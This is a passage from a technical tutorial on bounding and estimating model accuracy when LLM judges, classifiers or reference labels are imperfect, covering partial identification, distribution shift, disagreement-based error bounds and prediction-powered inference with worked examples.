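A score with more than two levels can give tighter bounds than this formula. Suppose each answer's score is the share of the three judges who passed it. The average score is 0.56, so if a and b are both 0.75, the formula gives a range of 0.413 to 0.747. At the lower end, every correct answer would have to score 1, so 41.3% of the answers would need three passes. Only 30.6% of the answers in the table got three, so the share of correct answers must be above 0.413.

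To test any other value, such as 0.45, we can mark the highest-scoring 45% of answers as correct. The incorrect answers then have the lowest average score they could have, 0.29. The assumption allows an average of at most 0.25, so θ can't be 0.45. Testing every value this way narrows the interval to [0.500, 0.711]. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting set is sharp, and in their simulation with five repeated prompts it was 29% narrower than the interval from the average alone. With a pass/fail score, the test doesn't narrow the interval, because the average already describes the whole distribution.

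Evaluators may find it easier to check how often answers are correct within an event, meaning a chosen set of verdict patterns. One such event is that a majority of the judges pass an answer, which happened for 58.3% of the answers. If a labelled sample showed that at least 90% of these answers are correct, θ would be at least 0.9 × 0.583 = 0.525. If at least 80% of the answers that the majority failed are incorrect, θ is at most 1 − 0.8 × 0.417 = 0.666. Chen and colleagues warn that evaluators should choose the events before looking at the unlabelled data. Evaluators who try many events and keep the one with the tightest bound will tend to pick one whose labelled sample gave a tight bound by chance, unless they correct for the search.

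The linear program over the table's eight rows, which earlier gave limits on the judges' accuracy, can also combine all such knowledge into limits on θ. For example, a sensitivity of at least 0.85 for judge 1 becomes the linear condition that judge 1 passed at least 85% of the correct answers.

Suppose the minimum sensitivities of judges 1, 2 and 3 are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, and every specificity is at least 0.75. Of the three judges taken separately, judge 1 gives the narrowest interval for θ, 0.493 to 0.729. The linear program narrows this to 0.500 to 0.711 by also using the patterns of agreement among the judges. At a θ of 0.729, for instance, no choice of which answers are correct would allow all three judges to reach their minimum sensitivities at once.

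### The toxicity study

Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on 1,000 chatbot responses that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 had each classified as toxic or not. Experts determined the true labels, and 65.0% of the responses were toxic. A toxicity flag counts as a pass here, so θ is 0.650. The last column shows the bounds when each model's measured sensitivity and specificity are used as minimums.

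| Model | Share flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bounds on θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.562 | 0.795 | 0.871 | 0.497 to 0.707 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.483 | 0.662 | 0.849 | 0.391 to 0.730 |
| Claude-2 | 0.272 | 0.345 | 0.863 | 0.156 to 0.789 |

All three intervals contain the true value, and their overlap is GPT-4's interval. The linear program gave the same interval to four decimal places, so the pattern of agreement did not narrow it further in this case.

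The Rogan-Gladen correction would give an estimate of 0.65 for every row of this table, because the rates and the true labels come from the same responses. The intervals are wide only because they use the rates as minimums. The intervals still hold if the models are better than measured, but not if the models are worse.

To allow for the second possibility, Chen and colleagues replaced the six measured rates with lower confidence limits that all hold at once with 95% probability. GPT-4's sensitivity fell to 0.755 and its specificity to 0.823, which widened the interval to between 0.468 and 0.744. This calculation still treats the shares of responses flagged as exact figures. A complete version would measure those shares on separate responses and allow for their sampling error.

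If the evaluator has the number of flags but not the models' names, the range roughly doubles. Chen and colleagues report 0.348 to 0.731, but they used only the average number of flags. Applying their own test for graded scores to the full distribution of counts gives 0.452 to 0.731. The names are therefore still worth keeping, but more than half of the reported loss comes from averaging the counts. For another 28,194 responses, only the counts were available, and the average-based interval runs from 0.554 to 1, which sets no upper limit.

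### When the judge is the unknown

So far, the evaluator knew something about the judge and wanted to estimate θ. Someone testing a new judge instead wants to know how accurate the judge is. They usually compare its verdicts with those of a reference, such as a human grader, and report the rate of agreement as accuracy. If the reference makes mistakes, the reported accuracy can be too high or too low.

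Obradović worked out sharp bounds for this case that hold however the two sets of errors are related. One application is to BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test that its maker compared with laboratory PCR tests on 460 people with symptoms.

| | PCR positive | PCR negative |
|---|---|---|
| BinaxNOW positive | 99 | 5 |
| BinaxNOW negative | 18 | 338 |

BinaxNOW detected 99 of the 117 people who tested positive on PCR, an apparent sensitivity of 84.6%. But earlier research suggests that PCR finds only about 90% of infections and almost never gives a false positive. The bounds follow in three steps.

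1. All 117 PCR positives were infected. If they are 90% of the infections, 130 people were infected, and PCR missed 13.
2. BinaxNOW certainly detected 99 of the 130. The five people positive only on BinaxNOW may or may not be among the 13 that PCR missed.
3. The true sensitivity is therefore between 99/130 and 104/130, or 76.1% to 80.0%.

The apparent sensitivity of 85% lies outside this range. Assuming PCR found 90% of all infections, BinaxNOW missed 20% to 24% of them, not 15%. If PCR found 95%, BinaxNOW's sensitivity would be 80.4% to 84.4%, which is still below the apparent figure.

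Among 877 people without symptoms in an independent study, the same method gives a sensitivity of 61.9% to 71.2%. Obradović narrows this range by assuming that BinaxNOW misses at least half of the infections that PCR misses, which makes its sensitivity at most 66.9%. The reason for the assumption is that PCR usually misses an infection because the swab picked up no virus, and a second swab from the same place will probably have picked up none either. US regulators had asked for an estimated sensitivity of at least 80%.

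The same reasoning applies to language-model judges. Suppose a human grader has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and a judge agrees with the human on 90% of answers, in equal numbers of passes and fails. The judge's true sensitivity and specificity could both be anything from 0.8 to 1. If both are 1, every disagreement is the human's mistake, and the judge is better than the human. A comparison that treats the human as perfect could never show this. If the judge has at least an even chance of repeating each of the human's mistakes, both rates are at most 0.9.

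In the three-judge table, if we know judge 1's rates exactly, then θ must be 0.6, but judge 2's rates can still vary widely. Without any assumption about shared errors, judge 2's sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.613 to 0.847, and its specificity, which rises with its sensitivity, anywhere from 0.52 to 0.87. Its accuracy is therefore between 58% and 86%.

### Which of two models is better

An evaluator may mainly want to know whether one model is more accurate than another. Suppose judge 1 passes 62% of model X's answers and 70% of model Y's, and has a sensitivity of at least 0.85 and a specificity of at least 0.75 on both. The accuracy θ is then between 0.493 and 0.729 for X, and between 0.600 and 0.824 for Y. These intervals overlap, so either model could be more accurate if the judge's sensitivity and specificity can differ between the models. In that case, the pass rates would prove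 that Y is more accurate only if judge 1 passed more than 79.7% of Y's answers.

Ameur and colleagues apply this rule to whole leaderboards. They rank one model above another only if its lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound, and give each model a range of possible ranks. Ranking the models by the midpoints of their intervals can be badly wrong, though it looks more informative. In 1,000 simulations where the midpoints were off by 2.5 percentage points in alternating directions, ranking by midpoint never gave the correct order, while the ranges always contained every model's true rank.

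If the judge has the same error rates on both models, we can conclude that Y is better even though the intervals overlap. The difference between the observed pass rates then equals J times the difference between the true pass rates. Since J is between 0.6 and 1 here, Y's observed lead of 8 points means a true lead of 8 to 13.3 points. Comparing the separate intervals can't establish this because it allows the judge's error rates to differ between the models.

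Models can be ranked without knowing even the minimum rates. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that a single judge's pass/fail verdicts determine the true ranking if the judge's error rates are the same for every model and J is positive. The models' accuracies remain unknown without those rates. Because a language model may be biased towards its own answers, Vossler and colleagues also consider judges whose error rates are the same for every model except themselves. In that case, two judges and four models are enough to determine the ranking.

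This result no longer holds with three or more grades. Suppose a judge gives 1 point to wrong answers, 2 to partly right answers and 3 to right answers.

| | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30% | 40% | 30% | 2.00 |
| Model Y | 39% | 20% | 41% | 2.02 |

If the judge is always right, Y is better. But suppose it gives 1 point to a fifth of the partly right answers and makes no other mistakes. Then 50% of X's answers and 25% of Y's are actually partly right, so the true averages are 2.10 for X and 2.07 for Y, and X is better. The judge treats both models alike in each case, and collecting more answers couldn't show which case is true. Large differences between models can still show which is better, because no plausible pattern of mistakes would reverse them.

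When the grades don't determine a ranking, Vossler and colleagues use prior distributions to describe which patterns of mistakes are likely. They had two fairly weak judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, grade 19 models on GPQA. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the true order, compared with 0.72 for averaging the judges' scores. On Omni-MATH, which has competition problems with three possible grades, their 95% intervals contained the true rank only 56% of the time. This rose to 90% when they allowed the judges' behaviour to vary widely between models. Priors can therefore give a usable ranking, but the reliability of its intervals depends on the assumptions about the judge.

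Even for pass/fail verdicts, the ranking can be wrong if the judge's error rates differ between models. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

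Such a correction can't repair a wrong order, because it divides the difference in pass rates by J. When J is positive, it is at most 1, so the difference keeps its sign and doesn't shrink. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. With an interval like that, the evaluator should say that the verdicts don't show which model is better.

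### When no value fits

Sometimes no value of θ fits both the verdicts and the assumptions. Suppose a vendor says that judge 1 passes at most 5% of incorrect answers and that judge 3 passes at least 90% of correct ones. Judge 1's pass rate of 62% then implies θ ≥ 0.57 / 0.95 = 0.600, while judge 3's pass rate of 50% implies θ ≤ 0.50 / 0.90 = 0.556. The identified set is empty, so at least one of the vendor's claims is false, but the verdicts don't show which.

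The full table can contradict an assumption that is consistent with the pass rates. Suppose judges 1 and 2 both have a sensitivity and specificity of at least 0.9. Their pass rates then allow any θ from 0.578 to 0.622. When judge 1 passes an answer and judge 2 fails it, either judge 1 has passed an incorrect answer or judge 2 has failed a correct one. Under the assumption, this can happen on at most 10% of answers, but in the table it happens on 17.2%.

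In a sample of answers, a small contradiction could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues calculate how far the observed shares would have to move for some value of θ to fit them, and compare that distance with the possible sampling error. In this example, one share has to move by 7.2 percentage points. Sampling error in a table of 10,000 answers and four patterns is at most 1.6 points with 95% confidence, so the evaluator can reject the claim.

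The Rogan-Gladen correction gives impossible answers for the same reason. If the judge's pass rate is below 1 − specificity, the estimate of θ is negative, and if it is above the sensitivity, the estimate exceeds 1. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a case where specificity was estimated from just three labels and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The study kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

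Some evaluators replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when GPT-5.4 classifies fewer than 3.2% of pairs of review comments as similar, because GPT-5.4's measured specificity was 96.8%. That figure comes from three mistakes on 94 pairs, so the true rate of such mistakes could be from about 1% to 9%. A negative estimate may therefore result only from a small error in the measured specificity, and reporting zero hides this uncertainty. The upper bound is more useful here because it doesn't depend on the specificity. If the classifier finds at least 80% of similar pairs and labels 2% of all pairs similar, then at most 2.5% of pairs are truly similar.

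Even that bound fails if the assumed sensitivity is wrong. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that looked for defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions. In one batch it flagged nothing, so assuming any positive sensitivity would give an estimate of zero defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23. The judge's sensitivity on that batch was zero, so no correction could have recovered the number of defects from its verdicts.

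## Carrying a measured error rate over to new data

The batch with the 23 missed defects shows how poorly a judge's past error rates can apply to new work. The same problem affects measurements of a model's own accuracy. Developers usually measure accuracy on a labelled test set, then use the model on new, unlabelled inputs. If those inputs follow a different pattern from the test set, which researchers call distribution shift, the measured accuracy may be wrong for them.

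### Why the new inputs can't settle accuracy

Suppose a classifier flags a message as toxic whenever it contains an insult. We have 1,000 labelled messages and 1,000 new ones. Of the new messages, 360 contain an insult and 640 don't, but we can't see which ones are toxic. Worlds A and B both fit what we can see.

| | Labelled messages | New messages, world A | New messages, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
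| Insult, toxic | 450 | 270 | 90 |
| Insult, harmless | 150 | 90 | 270 |
| No insult, toxic | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| No insult, harmless | 350 | 560 | 630 |
| Classifier's accuracy | 80% | 83% | 72% |

Suppose a filter flags every message that contains an insult, and it was 80% accurate on test data in which half the messages were toxic. Of 1,000 new, unlabelled messages, 360 contain insults. The filter's accuracy on them depends on what has stayed the same since the test. If 75% of messages with insults are still toxic, and 12.5% of those without, accuracy rises to 83%. If insults still appear in 90% of toxic messages and 30% of harmless ones, but only a tenth of all messages are now toxic, accuracy falls to 72%. Both cases are plausible. Without any assumptions, accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%, because all 360 messages with insults could be harmless and the other 640 toxic, or the reverse.

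Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this limit is general. Even if the analyst knows the full distribution of the labelled data and of the new inputs, so that there is no sampling error, they can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs only if some assumption determines how likely each label is for each new input.

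Anyone who knows how likely each label is can calculate any classifier's accuracy. But if worlds A and B both remain possible, we can build a classifier that gives each input whichever label is more likely in A than in B. This classifier must be more accurate in A, so we can't know its accuracy without knowing which world is the real one. In our example, it calls every message toxic and is right about 35% of the messages in A and 10% in B.

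Estimating accuracy is as hard as learning the correct labels if the method has to work for every classifier. But an assumption about how one particular classifier makes mistakes could be enough to determine its accuracy without determining the correct labels.

### Assumptions that make transfer work

World A results from assuming covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the chance that a given kind of message is toxic stays the same. The analyst can then reweight the labelled messages to match the new ones. Messages with insults fell from 60% to 36% of the total, so each labelled one counts as 0.6 of a message. Messages without insults rose from 40% to 64%, so each counts as 1.6. The classifier was right on 450 labelled messages with insults and 350 without, so its estimated accuracy on the new messages is (450 × 0.6 + 350 × 1.6) / 1,000 = 83%.

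World B follows if only the class shares change, an assumption called label shift. If a share π of the new messages is toxic, the share containing insults is 0.9 × π + 0.3 × (1 − π). Setting this equal to 0.36 gives π = 0.1. This calculation is the Rogan-Gladen correction with the classifier as the judge. The accuracy is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.72. The calculation fails if insults are equally common in toxic and harmless messages, just as the correction fails when J is zero.

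Unlabelled data can test only parts of these assumptions. For covariate shift, unlabelled data can show whether the labelled data include every kind of new input, which reweighting requires. They can't show whether each kind of input is still as likely to be toxic as before, because any mixture of familiar inputs could appear without those likelihoods changing.

Label shift is easier to refute. Any mixture of the old classes must contain between 30% and 90% insults, so a 20% share among the new messages would prove the assumption false. Other features provide more tests. If 10% of the labelled messages in each class were in Spanish, 10% of the new ones should be too, whatever the share of toxic messages. But passing these tests doesn't confirm label shift, since the new messages in world A would pass the insult test too.

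Because the same data can come from either kind of shift, Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method can be right in both cases. An analyst has to choose a method based on knowledge of what changed. If a forum has added a new group of users who write differently, assuming covariate shift may be reasonable. If a wave of abuse has raised the number of otherwise typical toxic messages, label shift fits better. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods commonly assume that only the inputs change, but population changes and data faults can occur together.

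### Estimates from confidence and disagreement

Many researchers have tried to estimate a model's accuracy from its behaviour on the new inputs. An early attempt was *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020), in which Deng and Zheng altered labelled images in thousands of ways and measured how accuracy fell as the images became less like the training data. They used this relationship to predict a digit classifier's accuracy on two real datasets. For photographs of house numbers, a linear version predicted 26.3% accuracy, and the true figure was 25.5%. For another set of handwritten digits, it predicted 50.1%, and the true figure was 64.1%.

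Garg and colleagues proposed using a model's confidence to estimate its accuracy on new data. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled answers above it equals the model's accuracy on those answers. They then use the share of new answers above the same threshold as the estimate of accuracy on the new data. In their tests, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones, but it assumes that the right threshold is the same for the new data.

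Another approach relies on the earlier finding that separately trained copies of a network disagree about as often as each is wrong. That finding comes from *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021), which built on a 2020 observation by Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal, who had trained the copies on separate data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, copies trained on the same data starting from different random weights had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the images.

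Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal on average if the collection of copies is calibrated. With two classes, calibration means that among all the images that 70% of the copies call a cat, 70% are cats, and likewise for every other percentage.

1. Two randomly chosen copies disagree if one says "cat" and the other "dog". The chance is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.
2. If the copies are calibrated, 70% of these images are cats, and a random copy is wrong about 30% of those. The other 30% are dogs, and a random copy is wrong about 70% of those. Its error rate is therefore 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

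If only half of these images were cats, the error rate would be 0.50, but the copies would still disagree 42% of the time. The problem is worse when all the copies make the same mistake, because then they don't disagree at all. So calibration rules out the kind of shared error that made the three-judge formulas give wrong results.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this argument is circular. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, and anyone with labels can measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper. Kirsch and Gal also found that calibration doesn't carry over from the old data. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds images from another source. On both datasets, calibration worsened as disagreement increased, and it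 was worse overall on CINIC-10.

This removes the guarantee, but disagreement can still be a useful signal. Kirsch and Gal themselves found that error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four image styles (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on a large image collection, disagreement roughly matched error in nine of the twelve combinations of training and test style. The exceptions, which nobody could have identified with certainty without labels, were photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches and sketches to photographs.

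### An upper bound on the error

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) look for an upper bound on the model's error rate on new data, instead of an estimate, in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. They train a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the model on the old data and disagree with it as often as possible on the new data. If the critic's answers were correct, the model's error rate would have risen by the difference between the two disagreement rates.

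Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of the old inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 5% of the old inputs and 40% of the new ones. The difference is 35 percentage points, so the bound on the new error rate is 45%, plus an allowance for sampling error. With 10,000 inputs in each set and 99% confidence, the allowance is 3.4 points.

The bound assumes that the model's error rises no more when measured against the true labels than when measured against the critic's. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is reasonable because the critic is trained to make the model look bad, while the true labels don't depend on the model. But their critics are simple, and the true labelling could be more complicated than any of them. Apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound, so confirming it requires labels for the new data.

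They compared the bound with earlier estimates on 11 image benchmarks. The results below are for networks that were not trained to make old and new data look alike.

| Method | Average difference from the true error rate | Shifts where the true error rate was no higher than the method's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| Confidence threshold | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Bound, with a critic that uses the model's output scores | 15.0 points | 99% |
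| Bound, with a critic that uses the model's internal features | 28.1 points | 100% |

The confidence threshold gave the closest estimates on average, but it understated the error rate in 70% of the shifts. The earlier methods also tended to overestimate accuracy most when it had fallen furthest. The bound is therefore a better choice for someone deciding whether a model is safe to use, although an average gap of 15 or 28 points will often make it too loose to help.

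The bound is less reliable for networks trained with methods that make their internal features similar for old and new data, because the critic then cannot treat the two differently. For those networks, the bound based on output scores held in only 75% of the shifts.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found another weakness. With more than two classes, the formula used to train the critic can favour a critic that isn't the harshest available, even with unlimited data, which makes the bound too low. Their replacement formula produced the harsher critic in almost 80% of 130 tests. But with either formula, when users asked for high confidence, the bounds failed more often than that confidence level allows, so calling them "almost provable" is too generous.

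### Label-free estimates in 2026

Researchers still publish estimates of this kind, usually with some added source of information. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that methods that use only the evaluated model's outputs become less reliable under distribution shift, and adds evidence from a large general-purpose model. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates error rates using the class shares in the training data as a reference. Most of its estimates were off by no more than 10 percentage points, which may be accurate enough to flag a failing detector but is too imprecise to compare two good ones.

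With language models, a second model can replace the separately trained copy. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measure the probability that the second model gives to the words in the first model's answer. On general knowledge, trivia and mathematics benchmarks, low probabilities identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did. This can help a reviewer decide which answers to check first, but turning the probabilities into an error rate would still take labels or an assumption about how they relate to errors.

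Models can also share an error that changes with the input. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities. All 15 tended to overestimate quantities below a million and underestimate those above a billion, so no weighted average of them could remove the bias in either range. An evaluator who had checked them only on quantities between a million and a billion, where they were closest to unbiased, would have expected much better results outside that range than the models produced.

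### When a judge's error rates don't transfer

An evaluator can make the same mistake by measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and using them for every model. Ameur and colleagues study this for AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. The judge reads the record of these actions, called a trajectory, to decide whether the agent succeeded. Here θ is the agent's true success rate.

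Let s₀, t₀ and J₀ be the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J on the labelled trajectories, and let s and t be its sensitivity and specificity on a new agent's trajectories. The judge passes a share θ × s + (1 − θ) × (1 − t) of the new agent's work. If its rates were still s₀ and t₀, it would pass θ × s₀ + (1 − θ) × (1 − t₀), and the Rogan-Gladen correction would return exactly θ. The correction adds a constant to the pass rate and divides by J₀, so its bias is the difference between these two pass rates divided by J₀:

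bias = [θ × (s − s₀) + (1 − θ) × (t₀ − t)] / J₀

Suppose a judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 on the labelled data. On a new agent whose true success rate θ is 0.6, the judge's sensitivity is only 0.7, while its specificity is still 0.8. The judge passes 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50% of the agent's work. Correcting this pass rate with the original error rates gives an estimated success rate of (0.50 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.429, which is 17.1 percentage points too low. The uncorrected pass rate was only 10 points too low, so the correction made the estimate worse.

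This can happen even if the judge treats both agents alike. Suppose it recognises 95% of successes in short trajectories and 45% in long ones, whichever agent produced them. If 90% of the successes in the labelled data were short, the judge's average sensitivity there was 0.9. If only half of the new agent's successes are short, the judge's average sensitivity falls to 0.7, even if the agents' names are hidden from it.

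The bias can also be zero even though the error rates have changed. If the specificity in this example fell to 0.5 as well, the judge would pass 62% of the work, and the correction would return the true value of 0.6. The judge would be much worse than before, but its extra mistakes would cancel out. A correct estimate on one agent is therefore weak evidence that the error rates will transfer to the next.

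A shared correction reverses the order of two agents if the worse agent's bias exceeds the better agent's bias by more than the true gap between them. For example, a second agent with a θ of 0.5 and no bias would rank above the first, at 0.429. In a simulation with four agents, Ameur and colleagues applied the correction using the judge's exact average rates on the labelled data. The corrected scores were still off by up to 24.5 percentage points, and they never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts.

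### Evidence from long trajectories

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 trajectories of agents using websites, and experts labelled each one. Ameur and colleagues report an earlier analysis of these data but did not rerun it. That analysis divided the trajectories into thirds by length and put those that reached a length limit in the longest group. The table gives the share of true successes that each judge recognised.

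| Judge | Shortest third | Longest third |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 84% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 48% |

An overall average does not show this fall. Lù and colleagues report that their GPT-4o judges recognised 80% to 83% of successes overall, and an evaluator could easily apply that figure to an agent that works in long trajectories. When the earlier analysis measured a judge's rates on all but one of the agents and applied them to the remaining one, the errors in the corrected success rates ranged from −18.6 to +9.7 percentage points.

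These figures don't show that length itself causes the errors, since longer trajectories may involve harder tasks. The judges are also old models by now, and newer ones may do better on long trajectories. An evaluator who wants to rely on a newer judge for long trajectories should measure its error rate on them.

Fiedler suggests checking whether the judge's J differs between two models before using the same error rates for both. A clear difference is a good reason not to share the rates, but finding none is not enough to justify sharing them. On mathematics questions, Mistral Large as judge had a J of 0.40 on Gemma's answers and 0.52 on Qwen's, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero. The two models' true accuracies were only 0.3 percentage points apart, but correcting both scores with the same error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, with an interval from 3.0 to 15.6.

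### What to report when labels don't cover the new cases

If trajectory length explains the change in the judge's error rates, an evaluator can measure those rates separately for short and long trajectories and use them to correct each group's pass rate. This works if each group's labelled data include both successes and failures and the judge's J is nonzero in each group. In the example above, J is only 0.25 for long trajectories, so the correction multiplies any sampling error in their pass rate by four.

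Dividing the data more finely makes the assumption more believable but requires more labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 groups, defined by length, type of task and use of tools, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures in each. With 600 labels, only 21% of the new agent's work fell into groups that met this requirement. With 4,800 labels, 80% did, but the estimated success rate was still off by 7.7 percentage points on average.

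When some groups don't have enough labels, the agent's overall success rate θ can only be narrowed to a range. Let ν be the share of all the agent's work that is both in a covered group and successful, which the corrected verdicts identify. Let ρ be the share of work in groups without enough labels. Anywhere from none to all of the work in those groups could have succeeded, so θ lies between ν and ν + ρ.

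In one of Ameur and colleagues' examples, ν is 0.445 and ρ is 0.20, so θ is between 0.445 and 0.645. The true value was 0.525. Applying the judge's error rates from short trajectories to all trajectories gave 0.431, which is below the range the labelled groups had already established.

Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If we have good reason to believe that the agent succeeds on 20% to 60% of the uncovered work, θ is between 0.445 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.485 and 0.445 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.565.

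### Judges that give probabilities

Some judges give a probability that an answer is correct, rather than a pass or a fail. Evaluators often use labelled answers to adjust these probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of answers with an adjusted probability of 0.8 are correct. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether such adjustments transfer between eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and summarisation. Most of their 13 judges were small open models.

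There is a proof that, without assumptions, no method can guarantee good probabilities on a new task from its unlabelled answers. Two scenarios can look identical without labels, yet any adjustment will be off by at least 25 percentage points on average in one of them. Reweighting the old labels works if only the inputs change and the weights are exact, but in practice evaluators have to estimate the weights.

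Even knowing how much a model's accuracy differs between an old task and a new one isn't enough to tell whether an adjustment from the old task will work on the new one. Afrin and Shihab construct two new tasks with the same change in accuracy and the same judge scores, but the old task's adjustment is perfect on one and off by 50 points on the other.

A few labels from the new task helped much more. Adjustments fitted to the old task did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for adjustments fitted to 16 labelled answers from the new task. The two kinds of adjustment used slightly different formulas, and each test had only 24 answers, so the exact difference is uncertain. But an evaluator who can label even 16 answers should probably choose them from the new data.

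## Labelling a random sample

The three-judge table alone is consistent with any θ from 0 to 1. Experts can estimate θ without assuming anything about the judges by labelling a random sample of the answers under evaluation. Suppose they label 400 of the 10,000 answers and find 240 correct. The estimate of θ is 0.60, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or 4.8 percentage points.

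The margin of error depends on how many answers are labelled and hardly at all on how many there are in total, so 400 labels would work almost as well for a million answers. Very rare failures, however, need much larger samples.

### Why the sample must be random

If the experts had chosen the 400 answers in some other way, finding 240 correct would prove only that between 2.4% and 98.4% of the 10,000 are correct, because the other 9,600 could be all wrong or all right. Random selection makes a badly unrepresentative sample improbable. If only half of the 10,000 answers were correct, fewer than 1 in 10,000 random samples of 400 would contain 240 or more correct ones. As with Freivalds' test, this probability comes from the evaluator's random draw, so it holds for any model and any questions.

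Labelling more answers doesn't correct a biased sample. Suppose an evaluator skips apparent failures to save time and labels 4,000 answers that judge 1 passed. If θ is 0.6 and judge 1 has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, about 87% of these answers will be correct. This figure has a margin of error of one point, but it overestimates θ by 27 points.

Skipping answers can also make a random sample non-random. Suppose the experts skip 40 of the 400 answers because they are hard to judge, and find 216 of the other 360 correct. That is 60%, but the share correct in the full sample could be anywhere from 54% to 64%, before accounting for sampling error.

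### Adding the judge's verdicts

An estimate based only on the labels does not use judge 1's verdicts on the other 9,600 answers. Suppose the true value of θ is 0.6 and a random sample of 400 answers gives these counts.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 passed | 226 | 34 | 260 |
| Judge 1 failed | 22 | 118 | 140 |
| Total | 248 | 152 | 400 |

The labels alone give an estimate of 0.62. But judge 1 passed 65% of this sample and only 62% of all the answers, so the sample probably contains slightly too many correct ones. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for this:

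1. Take the judge's pass rate on all the answers, 0.62.
2. In the labelled sample, subtract the judge's pass rate from the share that is correct: 0.62 − 0.65 = −0.03.
3. Add the two, which gives 0.59.

The augmented inverse-probability weighted (AIPW) estimator, which James Robins and colleagues developed in 1994 for missing data, first turns each verdict into a prediction. In the sample, 226 of the 260 answers that judge 1 passed were correct, so the prediction for a passed answer is 0.869. For a failed one it is 22/140, or 0.157. Each answer then gets a value:

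value = prediction + (label − prediction) / chance of being labelled

The second term applies only to labelled answers, and the estimate is the average of all 10,000 values. Here every answer had the same chance of being labelled and the predictions are the sample's own averages, so the second terms cancel and the estimate is 0.62 × 0.869 + 0.38 × 0.157 = 0.599.

| Method | Estimate of θ | 95% margin of error |
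|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.620 | 4.8 points |
| PPI | 0.590 | 3.7 points |
| AIPW | 0.599 | 3.5 points |

To match the AIPW margin with labels alone, the experts would have to label about 750 answers.

### Bad verdicts cost precision

PPI adds the average gap between labels and verdicts in a random sample to the judge's pass rate. Averaged over possible samples, this gap equals the gap among all the answers, so PPI is unbiased however large the judge's errors are.

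AIPW cancels prediction errors on average for each answer. For example, an incorrect answer might have a prediction of 0.87 and a 4% chance of being labelled. Its value is 0.87 if nobody labels it and 0.87 − 0.87/0.04 = −20.88 if an expert does. The average over the random draw is 0.96 × 0.87 − 0.04 × 20.88 = 0, which is the right value for an incorrect answer. Any other prediction would give the same average. This holds exactly only if the prediction doesn't depend on the answer's own label, so Ameur and colleagues divide the data into parts and predict each part using labels from the others.

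A bad judge can reduce precision. If judge 1 tossed a coin for each answer, the PPI margin would be 6.8 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge. AIPW would estimate that passed and failed answers were correct equally often, so its margin would be 4.8 points, the same as with labels alone. If the judge were always wrong, PPI's margin would grow to 9.5 points, but AIPW's would shrink to 1.0 because it would in effect reverse every verdict.

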